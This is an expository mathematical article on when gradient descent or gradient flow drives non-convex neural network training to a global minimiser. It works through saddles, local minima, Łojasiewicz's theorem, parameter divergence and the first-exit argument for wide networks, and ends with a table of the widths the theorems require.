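# Convergence of gradient descent to a global minimiser in non-convex neural network training as training time goes to infinity

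## What does it mean for training to reach a global minimiser?

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training is the search for parameter values that make the function's outputs match given targets. Nearly all training uses some form of gradient descent, which moves the parameters a little at a time in the direction that lowers the error fastest. The method uses only the local slope of the error, so it could stop where the slope is zero but the error is still large. Large networks often reach errors near zero anyway. For several classes of model, mathematicians have proved that gradient descent converges to the lowest possible error under two idealisations: the network is very wide or infinitely wide, and training never stops.

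### Networks, losses and gradient flow

Many of these proofs concern a network with a single hidden layer. For an input x its output is

f(x; θ) = N^(−β) · Σᵢ cᵢ σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), with i running from 1 to N.

Each term of the sum is a hidden unit, and the number of units N is the width. The activation function σ is fixed and nonlinear, such as tanh, and θ stands for all the cᵢ, wᵢ and bᵢ. The factor N^(−β) controls the scale of the sum as N grows. In *Global Convergence of Adjoint-Optimized Neural PDEs*, Riedl, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2025) take β between ½ and 1.

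Suppose the training data are n inputs xⱼ with targets yⱼ. The residual r is the list of errors, rⱼ = f(xⱼ; θ) − yⱼ, and the squared loss is half its squared length:

J(θ) = ½ Σⱼ rⱼ² = ½|r|².

A global minimiser is a θ at which J takes its lowest possible value. If the network can fit every example exactly, that value is zero.

Gradient descent replaces θ by θ − η∇J(θ), again and again, where ∇J is the vector of partial derivatives of the loss and η is a small step size. Theorists usually study a continuous version, gradient flow:

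dθ/ds = −α(s) ∇J(θ(s)).

Here s is training time and α(s) is the learning rate. *Convergence of gradient flow for learning convolutional neural networks* (Diederen, Rauhut and Terstiege, 2026) describes ordinary gradient descent as an Euler discretisation of this flow. Each step computes the velocity and follows it in a straight line for a short time, then the next step computes it again. The flow leaves out the error from finite steps and the noise of stochastic gradient descent, the usual method in practice, which estimates each gradient from a random sample of the data.

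### Where the flow can stop

The flow stops only at a stationary point, where ∇J = 0. Such a point may be a global minimiser, a local minimiser that has no better point nearby but has one further away, or a saddle, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

A network with two parameters shows the difficulty. Let its output be ab and its only target be 1, so that the loss is J = ½(ab − 1)². Every point on the hyperbola ab = 1 is a global minimiser. The origin is also stationary, with loss ½, but it is a saddle. Near the origin, moving away from it lowers the loss along the line a = b and raises it along the line a = −b. Gradient flow started at (1, −1) stays on the line a = −b and converges to the origin. From any point off that line, it converges to a point on the hyperbola.

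As a function of the output u = ab, this loss is ½(u − 1)², a parabola. It is convex, meaning that its value midway between two points never exceeds the average of its values at those points, and a convex function has no stationary points other than global minimisers. The loss is not convex as a function of a and b, because it is zero at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but ½ halfway between them. The map from parameters to outputs makes it non-convex. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, describe the same situation for networks in general, with a cost that is convex in the network's function but highly non-convex in its parameters.

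Full-sized networks have the same defect for similar reasons. Swapping two hidden units, with all their weights, leaves the output unchanged, so a layer of r distinct units has r! equivalent arrangements. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) uses this count for the number of copies of a minimum. Averaging the weights of two copies generally gives a different and worse function. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) constructs paths between copies that pass through a stationary point where two units coincide.

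The loss isn't convex near a good solution either. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) point out in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* that a model with more parameters than data points typically has a curved surface of exact solutions. A straight line between two nearby solutions leaves the surface, and the loss along it rises above zero. The smallest example is the equation ab = 1, whose solutions form a hyperbola.

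Training a network of finite size can fail to reach the global minimum. In *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, Do, Jentzen and Riekert (2025) studied activation functions with a flat stretch, such as ReLU, which is zero for all negative inputs. If the random starting weights put a unit on the flat stretch for every input, the gradient for its incoming weights is zero and the unit stays inactive. Do and colleagues proved that, with positive probability, the expected error stays above its optimum throughout training. Their general theorem does not quantify this probability, but they also show that it approaches one for sufficiently deep networks.

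Infinite width removes much of this difficulty in ordinary regression, because the limiting problem is convex in the network's function. This does not hold for every model. In *Global Convergence of DGM and PINN Algorithms for Solving Nonlinear PDEs*, Sirignano, Spiliopoulos and Cohen (2026) train a network to solve a nonlinear differential equation, and the training dynamics remain nonlinear even at infinite width.

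### Two equations for the loss and the residual

Two short calculations underlie almost every convergence proof in this area. For the loss, the chain rule gives dJ/ds = ∇J · dθ/ds, and inserting the flow equation yields

dJ/ds = −α |∇J|².

The loss never rises and is never negative, so it converges to some value, as *Convergence results for gradient flow and gradient descent systems* (2023) proves for a constant learning rate. The equation does not guarantee that this value is the minimum. The quantity that multiplies −α, here |∇J|², is called the dissipation Q.

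The other calculation follows the residual. The gradient of the squared loss is ∇J = Σⱼ rⱼ ∇f(xⱼ), a sum of the output gradients weighted by the errors. The i-th residual changes at the rate ∇f(xᵢ) · dθ/ds, so

drᵢ/ds = −α Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ rⱼ, where Kᵢⱼ = ∇f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xⱼ),

or, for the whole list at once,

dr/ds = −αKr.

*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) states this equation with α = 1. The matrix K is the tangent kernel. Its entry Kᵢⱼ measures how much correcting the error on example j shifts the output on example i. In general, K changes during training because the gradients depend on θ. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, who introduced the kernel under this name, proved that it stays constant in the limit of infinite width, under a suitable scaling of the weights. The residual then obeys a linear equation. When the data fill a region instead of forming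 a finite list, r becomes a function and K an operator on functions, but the equation keeps its form.

The two calculations fit together, because

|∇J|² = |Σⱼ rⱼ ∇f(xⱼ)|² = r · Kr.

This expression is a squared length, so K has no negative eigenvalues, and the gradient vanishes exactly when Kr = 0. When the network can fit the data, a bad stationary point is one where the residual r is nonzero but Kr = 0. In the two-parameter example, K = a² + b², which is zero only at the origin, the only bad stationary point.

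### Learning rates and effective time

Many training runs lower the learning rate as they go. Sirignano and colleagues keep it constant in training time, while Riedl and colleagues require a decreasing rate with

∫ α ds = ∞ and ∫ α² ds < ∞, both integrals running from zero to infinity.

Their example is α = 1/(1 + s).

The effective time τ is the integral of the learning rate α up to training time s. For α = 1/(1 + s), it equals log(1 + s), which grows without bound but very slowly, reaching 5 at s ≈ 147 and 10 only at s ≈ 22,000. For the steeper schedule α = 1/(1 + s)², effective time never exceeds 1. A single residual with K = 1 decays as e^(−τ), so under the steeper schedule at least 1/e of it, about 37%, remains however long training runs. The limit theorems require infinite effective time because unlimited training time does not help if the learning rate decays too fast.

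Measured in effective time, the flow loses its learning rate altogether. Since dτ = α ds, the flow equation becomes

dθ/dτ = −∇J(θ).

The learning-rate schedule changes how fast the parameters move but not the path they follow. So a limit proved for one schedule with infinite effective time holds for every such schedule, including a constant rate. The limit of the noiseless flow cannot depend on the condition on ∫ α², which comes from the theory of noisy gradient steps, where it keeps the accumulated noise finite.

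Measuring training time by accumulated learning rate is also useful in experiments. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) tested this with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, using a learning rate that rose during the first 1% of steps and then fell to a tenth of its peak. Its theory predicts that the loss follows a power law in accumulated learning rate rather than in the number of steps, and the measured curves supported the prediction. The equivalence is no longer exact when gradients are noisy. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) also rewrites the flow in this way, but needs an extra term for the loss that noisy gradients add, and that term depends on the learning-rate schedule.

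### Four meanings of "convergence"

In a theorem, "training converges" can mean any of four things as training time goes to infinity: the gradient goes to zero, the loss goes to its lowest possible value, the output function approaches a limit, or the parameters approach a limit. These claims are easy to confuse, and most of them can hold without some of the others.

The gradient can vanish while the loss stays high. In the two-parameter example, when the flow starts at (1, −1), the gradient goes to zero and the parameters and output converge, but the loss tends to ½.

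The loss can approach its infimum without the parameters converging. *SAD Neural Networks* (Kranz, Gallon and colleagues, 2025) considers networks with smooth activations such as tanh that learn a polynomial of degree two or more. With a large enough network and dataset, the loss can come arbitrarily close to zero, but no choice of parameters makes it exactly zero, so there is no global minimiser. A gradient flow that starts with a low enough loss drives the loss to zero while the parameters diverge to infinity. Parameters can also stay bounded and still fail to converge. *Non-sufficiency of smoothness in the gradient conjecture* (2024) recalls the "Mexican hat" functions, on which a gradient flow keeps winding and approaches every point of a circle, even though the loss converges.

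The output function can converge to the target in a sense too weak to bring the loss to zero. Riedl and colleagues prove weak convergence, which means that the average of the error multiplied by any fixed test function goes to zero. This can happen when the error oscillates ever more finely without getting smaller, in which case the loss, which measures the error's size, does not go to zero. Conversely, a loss that goes to zero may not guarantee that the network converges to the solution. In the setting of Sirignano and colleagues, the loss measures how badly the network violates an equation rather than its distance from the solution, so they need separate theorems for the convergence of the loss and of the network.

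Parameters can converge to a point that is not a global minimiser. Diederen and colleagues prove that the parameters of linear convolutional networks (image-processing networks without activation functions) always converge to a stationary point under the squared loss and a mild condition on the data, but they do not show that this point is a global minimiser. In *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026) study a class of infinitely wide models that includes attention layers. They assume that gradient flow converges and prove that its limit is then a global minimiser.

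### Training time and new data

Even the strongest of these conclusions puts no bound on how long training takes. Suppose K is constant, one of its eigenvalues is 0.01, and the learning rate is 1/(1 + s). The matching component of the residual shrinks as e^(−0.01τ) = (1 + s)^(−0.01). This goes to zero, but training has to run until s is about 10^100 to cut it by a factor of ten. A usable estimate of training time requires a rate of convergence, which a theorem that only establishes the limit doesn't provide.

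A global minimiser of the training loss also does not guarantee good performance on new data. In a regression problem, the loss depends only on the network's outputs at the training inputs. Jacot and colleagues note that a reasonably large network can fit random labels, and zero loss on such data is useless for prediction. In their infinite-width equation, the error shrinks fastest along the directions with the largest eigenvalues of the kernel. They take this as a reason for early stopping, which means ending training before the network has fitted the noise in its data. On noisy data, the best time to stop may be long before the loss is near its minimum.

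## What does unlimited training time guarantee on its own?

Gradient flow lowers the loss at the rate αQ, where the dissipation Q is the squared length of the gradient. Adding this up over the whole of training gives

∫ αQ ds = J(0) − J(∞) ≤ J(0),

where J(0) is the starting loss and J(∞) the value that the loss approaches. The total dissipation therefore never exceeds the starting loss.

If Q stayed above some positive level ε forever, the integral would be at least ε times the effective time. When effective time is infinite, this contradicts the bound, so Q must fall below every positive level at arbitrarily late times. The bound also limits how long the gradient can stay large, since Q can exceed ε for at most J(0)/ε units of effective time. For example, if the starting loss is ½, Q exceeds 0.01 for at most 50 units.

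This holds for any differentiable, non-negative loss, but it is a weak conclusion. The 50 units could come at any point in training, so the bound alone does not rule out brief spikes in Q very late in training. Some proofs need a separate argument to exclude them. More importantly, a small gradient does not imply a small loss.

The examples below use a constant learning rate of 1, so that training time and effective time coincide.

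### The smallest example in full

Take again the loss J(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)², with residual r = ab − 1. The flow equations are

da/ds = −rb and db/ds = −ra.

The rate of change of a² − b² is −2rab + 2rab = 0, so this quantity stays at its starting value c throughout training. The kernel K = a² + b² satisfies K² = c² + 4(ab)², so K never falls below |c|.

From the starting point (1, 0), c = 1 and K never falls below 1. The residual r starts at −1 and obeys dr/ds = −Kr, so its size is at most e^(−s). The limit must satisfy ab = 1 and a² − b² = 1, which gives about (1.272, 0.786). K rises to √5 ≈ 2.24 there, so the residual eventually shrinks faster than the bound requires.

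The start that leads to the saddle, (1, −1), has c = 0 and so lacks this protection. The flow on the line a = −b is da/ds = −a(1 + a²), so both parameters shrink to zero from any start on that line. The residual rises only from −2 to −1 when the start is (1, −1).

Solving dr/ds = −Kr explains both outcomes:

r(s) = r(0) · exp(−∫ K), with the integral running from 0 to s.

A nonzero residual converges to zero exactly when the accumulated kernel, the integral of K over all of training, is infinite. When training starts at (1, 0), the accumulated kernel grows at least as fast as s, so the residual converges to zero. When training starts at (1, −1), it totals only log 2 ≈ 0.69, which halves the residual.

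With several data points, let λ(s) be the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix K at time s. The same calculation gives |r(s)| ≤ |r(0)| · exp(−∫₀ˢ λ(u) du), so the residual converges to zero if the integral of λ over all time is infinite. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the residual may have no component in the directions where K has small eigenvalues.

### Local minima and escape to infinity

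Models with a single parameter θ and a single target can fail in other ways. In the table, K is the squared derivative of the output.

| Output | Target | Start | θ goes to | Loss goes to | Accumulated kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ³ − 3θ | 3 | 0 | −1 | ½ | log 3 |
| 2θ/(1 + θ²) | 1 | −2 | −∞ | ½ | log 1.8 |
| e^(−θ) | 0 | 0 | +∞ | 0 | infinite |

The cubic has a local maximum of 2 at θ = −1, below the target of 3. Any small move from there lowers the output and raises the loss, so θ = −1 is a local minimum of the loss. An exact solution exists near θ = 2.10, but gradient descent from any start below θ = 1 converges to −1.

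The fraction 2θ/(1 + θ²) fits its target exactly at θ = 1. When θ < −1, its output is negative and rises towards 0 as θ decreases. A flow that starts there therefore keeps decreasing θ forever, and the loss decreases towards ½.

With the exponential output, θ = ½ log(1 + 2s) also goes to infinity, but the loss approaches its infimum of zero without reaching it. The kernel K = 1/(1 + 2s) goes to zero too, but slowly enough that its integral is infinite. A kernel that goes to zero therefore does not by itself prevent the loss from going to zero.

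### A path that circles for ever

Curry described the idea behind the "Mexican hat" functions, on which bounded parameters never settle, in 1944: a surface with a spiral gully that winds infinitely often around a circle. Mahony, Absil and Andrews (2004), in *Convergence of the Iterates of Descent Methods for Analytic Cost Functions*, give an explicit formula for such a surface. At radius ρ < 1 and angle φ it is

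J = e^(−w) · [1 − A sin(φ − w)], where w = 1/(1 − ρ²) and A = 4ρ⁴/(4ρ⁴ + (1 − ρ²)⁴),

and J = 0 for ρ ≥ 1. One trajectory of the gradient flow satisfies φ = w. As ρ approaches 1, w goes to infinity, and the path winds around the unit circle without end. It has made about eight turns by ρ = 0.99, where the loss is already down to about 10^(−22). The total dissipation is finite, as it must be, but the path is infinitely long.

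In this example the loss still approaches its minimum, but a small change to the function prevents that. If we add 1 to the function everywhere and then lower it to a minimum of 0 in a region well outside the circle, the path inside the circle stays the same, but its loss now tends to 1.

### Łojasiewicz's theorem

The hat function has derivatives of every order, but on the unit circle they all vanish. Its Taylor series there is zero, even though the function is positive just inside. An analytic function, one that equals its Taylor series near every point, cannot be this flat unless it is constant. Stanisław Łojasiewicz made this precise in 1965. Around any stationary point θ* of an analytic function J there are constants c > 0 and μ between 0 and 1 such that

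|∇J(θ)| ≥ c · |J(θ) − J(θ*)|^μ.

Near a stationary point of an analytic loss, the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its value at that point. Łojasiewicz used this in 1984 to show that a gradient flow on such a loss either goes to infinity or converges to a single point.

The proof, as Mahony and colleagues present it, bounds the length of the path. If the flow does not run to infinity, it keeps returning to the neighbourhood of some point θ*, and the loss falls towards J(θ*). Write E = J − J(θ*) for the loss still to be lost. The speed |dθ/ds| equals |∇J|, so

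dE/ds = −|∇J| · |dθ/ds| ≤ −c E^μ · |dθ/ds|.

Dividing by E^μ and integrating from a time s₁ onwards gives

remaining path length ≤ E(s₁)^(1−μ) / (c(1 − μ)).

The inequality holds only near θ*, but the right-hand side shrinks to zero as E does, so after a late enough visit the remaining path is too short to leave the neighbourhood. A path of finite length converges. Its limit is stationary, because otherwise Q would stay above some positive constant near the limit and the total dissipation would be infinite.

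In the two-parameter example, the bound is close to the actual path length. When training starts at (1, 0), the kernel K stays at least 1, so |∇J| = √K · |r| ≥ √2 · J^(1/2). With c = √2, μ = ½ and a starting loss of ½, the formula gives an upper bound of 1, and the actual length is about 0.84.

The exponent μ determines the speed of convergence, which is exponential when μ = ½ and slower for larger μ. For J = θ⁴, μ is ¾ and θ decays only like s^(−1/2). Łojasiewicz's inequality guarantees that an exponent exists but does not give its value, so the theorem gives no estimate of training time.

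The theorem also does not distinguish good stationary points from bad ones. The losses ½(ab − 1)² and ½(θ³ − 3θ − 3)² are polynomials and therefore analytic. Flows that end at the saddle (0, 0) of the first loss or the local minimum θ = −1 of the second both satisfy the theorem's conclusion.

The result also holds for algorithms that take steps of finite size. Mahony and colleagues require that each step lower the loss by at least a fixed fraction of the gradient's length times the step's length, and that the algorithm stop moving if it stops lowering the loss.

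### Keeping the parameters bounded

For an analytic loss, we still have to show that the weights do not escape to infinity. This was the hard step in Diederen and colleagues' 2026 proof for linear convolutional networks. Each layer of such a network slides a short list of weights, its filter, along its input. Because the network has no activation functions, its layers together act as one convolution with a longer filter v.

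Because the loss falls, the outputs on the training data stay bounded. If the training inputs span the whole input space, v stays bounded too. This alone does not bound the filters of the separate layers, since multiplying one filter by 1,000 and dividing another by 1,000 leaves v unchanged. Training cannot make the filters drift in this way, because the difference between the squared lengths of any two filters stays constant, just as a² − b² does.

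That would be enough if each filter were a single number, but longer filters could conceivably grow together while their effects cancel in v. Diederen and colleagues rule this out by treating each filter's entries as the coefficients of a polynomial, so that stacking layers multiplies the polynomials. They prove that if a polynomial of degree n has coefficients whose absolute values sum to at most T, with T ≥ 1, it can be split into linear factors for which the same sum is at most 6nT each. A bounded product can therefore have large factors only if other factors are scaled down to compensate, and the conserved differences limit that. The filters therefore stay bounded, and by Łojasiewicz's theorem they converge.

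Whether the limit is a global minimiser is an open question. Diederen and colleagues cite a partial answer, which is that for a convex loss and filters that move one position at a time, a stationary point is a global minimiser if the filters' polynomials have no common roots. The two-parameter example is a network of this kind, with two filters of length one. At its saddle, both polynomials are identically zero and share every root, so the criterion does not apply. For linear networks with fully connected layers, earlier work shows that the flow reaches a global minimiser from almost every start.

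### Networks whose parameters diverge

With nonlinear activations, the parameters may diverge to infinity. Kranz and colleagues extend Łojasiewicz's alternative to fully connected networks with activations such as tanh, softplus and GELU: either the flow converges to a stationary point or its parameters diverge. They also show that the loss has only finitely many possible limits, so there is some ε > 0 such that if the loss comes within ε of its infimum, it converges to the infimum. In the two-parameter example, the only possible limits are 0 and ½, so a loss that drops below ½ must converge to 0. The theorem does not give a value of ε for larger networks.

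The reason for the divergence with polynomial targets is easy to see with x². The output of a tanh network grows at most linearly as x goes to infinity, so it cannot equal x² everywhere. Yet two hidden units can come as close as desired on any bounded interval. By Taylor's formula,

[σ(b + εx) + σ(b − εx) − 2σ(b)] / (ε² σ″(b)) ≈ x²,

for any b at which the second derivative σ″(b) is not zero. The error vanishes as ε goes to zero, but the output weights grow like 1/ε².

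The parameters of ReLU networks can diverge too, if the target has a jump. In *Blow up phenomena for gradient descent optimization methods*, Gallon, Jentzen and Lindner (2022) considered networks with one input and one hidden layer, trained on a step function that is 0 on the left half of an interval and 1 on the right half. Two hidden units can form a ramp between the two levels, and the loss goes to zero as the ramp becomes steeper, but no finite slope produces a jump. Gallon and colleagues proved that all stationary points have a loss above some positive threshold. A gradient flow that starts below the threshold cannot converge to any of them, so its parameters go to infinity. Their theorem does not establish that the loss then goes to zero.

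Whether a global minimiser exists depends on the activation. If the target is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its steepness is bounded, a ReLU network of this kind always has one. For tanh, softplus and several other smooth activations, Gallon and colleagues found polynomial targets for which no global minimiser exists. Adding a penalty on the squared size of the parameters ensures that one exists in every case, as Kranz and colleagues note, but it also changes the loss.

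Divergence is slow when it happens. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the total dissipation gives

|θ(s)| ≤ |θ(0)| + √(s · J(0)),

so with a starting loss of 1, the parameters need at least 10,000 units of training time to move a distance of 100. In experiments with stochastic gradient descent and Adam, Kranz and colleagues saw the parameters grow as the loss fell. This happened with polynomial targets, two differential equations and the classification of handwritten digits, and it did not require the near-optimal start that their theorem assumes. Their proof covers only the continuous flow.

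### Why almost every start misses a saddle

Saddles are the least worrying stationary points where a flow can end. In the two-parameter example, the flow reaches the saddle only from starting points on the line a + b = 0. The sum p = a + b measures the distance from this line and obeys dp/ds = −rp. Since −r = 1 − ab is at least 1 while ab is not positive, p grows at least as fast as e^s until ab turns positive. From (1, −0.99), where p is 0.01, the flow reaches ab = 0 in less than 2.7 units of training time and ends at a global minimiser, at about (1.005, 0.995).

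*Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) proved a general version for gradient descent with finite steps. A saddle is strict if the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has a negative eigenvalue there, so that the loss curves downwards in some direction. Let L be a bound on how fast the gradient changes from point to point. If the step size is below 1/L and the starting point is drawn from a distribution with a density, gradient descent converges to any given strict saddle with probability zero.

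Points from which gradient descent stays near the saddle forever lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, like the line a = −b in the plane, and so have zero volume. A run that converges to the saddle must reach this surface after some number k of steps. Because the step size is small, each step is a smooth, invertible map, so the starting points that reach the surface in k steps also have zero volume. The union of these sets over all k contains every starting point that converges to the saddle, and it still has zero volume.

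Saddles of neural networks often form continuous families instead of isolated points, and *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends the result to that case. *Distributed Gradient Methods for Nonconvex Optimization* (2020) states the corresponding result for gradient flow, covering a broad class of saddles.

Losses built from products of three or more factors have saddles that are not strict. For example, ½(xyz − 1)² is approximately ½ − xyz near the origin, so all its second derivatives vanish at the origin. Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg (2025), in *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up*, handle such points by separating the trajectory's distance from the saddle from the direction in which it approaches. After a suitable rescaling of time, the direction follows a gradient flow on the unit sphere, which in this example is the gradient flow of −xyz. Trajectories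 from almost every starting point avoid the saddle if the rest points of this flow are isolated and each of them either leads downhill or is unstable on the sphere. Achour and colleagues verify these conditions for the three-factor example.

Escape from such a saddle takes longer. On the line x = y = z, the flow near the origin is approximately dx/ds = x², so escape from a start at x = 0.01 takes about 100 units of training time. With two factors, escape from the same start on the line a = b takes about 5.

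Avoiding saddles does not prevent convergence to bad local minima, and Lee and colleagues claim convergence only to local minimisers. Absil and Kurdyka (2006), in *On the stable equilibrium points of gradient systems*, proved that for an analytic loss the local minima are exactly the stable points of the flow, meaning that trajectories that start close enough to them stay close. A bad local minimum therefore traps a neighbourhood of starting points, and a random start can land there with positive probability. For the cubic model, the trapped region is the half-line θ < 1. Jentzen and Riekert (2024), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, construct examples of such minima in neural networks. Proofs at infinite width can avoid the local minima of finite networks, but what they imply for a finite network depends on whether the limits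 of width and training time can be interchanged.

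## How does a first-exit argument prove that a wide network fits a finite dataset?

In the two-parameter example, a conserved quantity keeps the kernel K away from zero for most starting points. Nonlinear networks generally have no such quantity to keep the smallest eigenvalue of their kernel away from zero. The argument for wide networks is instead that this eigenvalue stays away from zero throughout some region around the starting point, and the parameters never move far enough to leave that region.

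### The argument step by step

Let G be the matrix whose rows are the output gradients ∇f(xⱼ), so that ∇J = Gᵀr and K = GGᵀ. Let λ > 0 be the smallest eigenvalue of K at the starting point θ(0). Let R be the radius of a ball around θ(0) in which the smallest eigenvalue of K is at least λ/2, and let M be the largest operator norm of G in this ball. The learning rate is 1.

The stopping time T is the first training time at which the parameters are at distance R from θ(0), or infinity if they never reach that distance. Three bounds hold up to time T.

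1. The residual shrinks exponentially. The smallest eigenvalue is at least λ/2, so |r(s)| ≤ |r(0)| · e^(−λs/2).
2. The parameters slow down at the same rate, because |dθ/ds| = |Gᵀr| ≤ M|r(0)| · e^(−λs/2).
3. Integrating this speed shows that the distance from the start is at most 2M|r(0)|/λ.

Now suppose 2M|r(0)|/λ is less than R. If T were finite, the distance at time T would be exactly R, but the third bound keeps it below R. So T is infinite, all three bounds hold forever, and the residual goes to zero. The path has finite length, so the parameters converge too, and their limit fits the data exactly. The proof therefore shows that an exact fit exists without assuming it at the start.

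The three steps use the eigenvalue bound only before the stopping time T, where it holds by definition. The argument is therefore not circular, even though the bound keeps the path short and the short path preserves the bound.

With a decreasing learning rate, s becomes effective time. The parameters stay in the ball under any schedule, but the bound on the residual goes to zero only if effective time goes to infinity.

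### One start where the argument closes and two where it fails

The argument applies to the earlier loss ½(ab − 1)² when the flow starts at (4, 0). K is the squared distance from the origin, so λ = 16. K falls to 8 at distance 2.83 from the origin, which gives R = 4 − 2.83 = 1.17. The largest stretch inside the ball is M = 5.17, and the starting residual is −1. The parameters can therefore travel at most 2 × 5.17/16 ≈ 0.65, which is less than R, so they never leave the ball. The absolute value of the residual is at most e^(−8s), and the flow ends near (4.008, 0.250), about 0.25 from the start.

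For the flow starting at (1, 0), λ is 1, R is 0.29 and the bound on the distance is 2.59. The bound is about 8.8 times R, so the argument doesn't prove convergence, though training still reaches a global minimiser well outside the ball. For the flow starting at (1, −1), the bound is 3.66 and R is 0.41. The ratio is again about 8.8, but this flow ends at the saddle, so the argument cannot distinguish the two cases. In this example, the argument works only if λ is more than about 8.8 times the size of the starting residual.

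### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality

The eigenvalue bound is a special case of a condition on the loss. A loss whose lowest value is zero satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality on a set if there is a constant m > 0 with

½|∇J|² ≥ m · J

everywhere in the set. This is Łojasiewicz's inequality with exponent ½, except that it holds on a whole set and with a known constant. For the squared loss,

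½|∇J|² = ½ r·Kr ≥ ½ λ_min(K) · |r|² = λ_min(K) · J,

so the inequality holds with m equal to the lowest value that the smallest eigenvalue λ_min(K) takes on the set. A stationary point in the set must then have zero loss.

The classical version of the inequality has J minus its lowest value on the right-hand side. *Fit without fear* (2021) points out that this version cannot be checked point by point, which may be why optimisation theorists have used it little. It also notes that the inequality, unlike convexity, allows a curved set of minimisers. Liu and colleagues use the version with J alone and prove that if it holds in a ball whose radius is a fixed multiple of M|r(0)|/m, the ball contains an exact solution and gradient descent converges to one exponentially fast.

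Łojasiewicz's path-length bound also improves the third step of the exit argument. With m = λ/2, it bounds the path length by √(2/λ) · |r(0)|, without the factor M. Starting from (4, 0), the bound is 0.35 instead of 0.65. An exact solution in the ball must lie at least |r(0)|/M from the start, which is 0.19 here.

The eigenvalue condition requires at least as many parameters as data points. With fewer, K always has a zero eigenvalue, and Liu and colleagues show that the inequality then fails for some choice of targets. When there are more parameters than data points, they expect K to be singular only on a thin set of parameters, typically of dimension one less than the number of data points. In the two-parameter example with one data point, this set is the origin. For networks slightly too small to fit all the data, they require the inequality only where the loss is at least ε, and gradient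 descent then brings the loss below ε.

### Why width helps

Consider a network with one hidden layer, scale factor N^(−1/2), fixed output weights cᵢ = ±1 and no biases. Training changes only the incoming weights wᵢ, and every input has length 1. The kernel is

Kⱼₖ = (xⱼ·xₖ) · (1/N) Σᵢ σ′(wᵢ·xⱼ) σ′(wᵢ·xₖ).

This is an average over hidden units, so for random starting weights it settles near a fixed matrix as N grows. The gradient for a single unit, however, carries the factor N^(−1/2). If the slope of σ is at most 1, no unit moves further than

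2√n · |r(0)| / (λ√N).

Each unit moves less in a wider network, but the residual shrinks at the same rate. The total movement does not vanish, because the small changes in all N units add up to the distance an exact fit requires.

For a smooth activation, a short calculation gives a sufficient width. Let B bound |σ″|. A total weight change of size d changes G by at most B√(n/N) · d. The smallest eigenvalue of K is the square of the smallest singular value of G, which starts at √λ and has to fall by 0.29√λ before the eigenvalue halves. The radius of the ball is therefore at least 0.29√(λN/n)/B. This exceeds the path length √(2/λ) · |r(0)| whenever

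N > 23.4 · B² n |r(0)|² / λ².

For tanh, B is about 0.77. With 100 examples, an average squared error of 1 at the start and λ = 0.1, about 14 million hidden units are enough.

ReLU has no second derivative, so *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) bounds the change in the kernel by counting the units that switch on or off. For ReLU, Kⱼₖ is xⱼ·xₖ times the fraction of units that are active on both inputs, so it changes only when a unit switches. With Gaussian starting weights, moving a unit by at most R can change whether it is active on a given input only if |w·x| < R at the start, which has probability at most about 0.8R. Summing over all n² entries shows that the kernel stays close enough to its starting value if no unit moves further than a radius of order δλ/n², where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The stopping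 time is the first moment at which some unit has moved that far.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the starting residual satisfies |r(0)|² ≤ Cn/δ for some constant C. The bound on each unit's movement is then smaller than the radius once the width is of order n⁶/(λ⁴δ³), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel. Du, Poczós and colleagues prove that λ is positive if no two inputs are parallel. The paper's own movement bound lacks the factor 2, which affects only the constant. With n = 100 and λ = δ = 0.1, the width is 10¹⁹ times an unspecified constant.

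Gradient descent takes finite steps, which could jump over the edge of the region, so the proof for it uses induction. If the residual has shrunk as expected for k steps, the weights are still inside the region at step k + 1, and the residual shrinks again. The step size has to be of order λ/n². In experiments with 1,000 random points and random targets, wider networks converged faster, and their units moved less and switched less often.

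### How wide the theorems need the network to be

The earlier infinite-width theorem of Jacot and colleagues covers only training for a fixed, finite time S. The width needed for a given accuracy could grow with S, so the theorem doesn't cover a single network trained forever. For this reason, in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2018) say that Jacot and colleagues did not establish convergence to a global minimiser. In *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) credit them with global convergence, but only at infinite width. The two readings are compatible because the limiting linear equation converges when its kernel is positive definite, but this alone does not establish whether a finite network converges.

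An earlier theorem by Li and Liang covered finite two-layer networks, but the width it required grew with the target accuracy, so it did not guarantee that any fixed network would reach zero loss. The width required by the first-exit argument does not depend on the target accuracy or the training time.

Du, Lee and colleagues extended the argument to deep networks with smooth activations and to residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. Allen-Zhu and colleagues treated deep ReLU networks, stochastic gradient descent and other losses. The table gives the order of the widths for squared loss, where H is the number of hidden layers. The rows for deep networks in the two 2018 papers leave out factors that depend on the data.

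| Theorem | Network | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Du, Poczós and colleagues | one hidden layer, ReLU | n⁶/(λ⁴δ³) |
| Du, Lee and colleagues | deep, smooth | n⁴ · 2^(O(H)) |
| Du, Lee and colleagues | deep, smooth, residual | n⁴H² |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | deep, ReLU | n³⁰H³⁰ · log²(1/ε) |
| Liu and colleagues | deep, smooth | n / (m^(6H+2) · (λ − m)²), up to logarithms |

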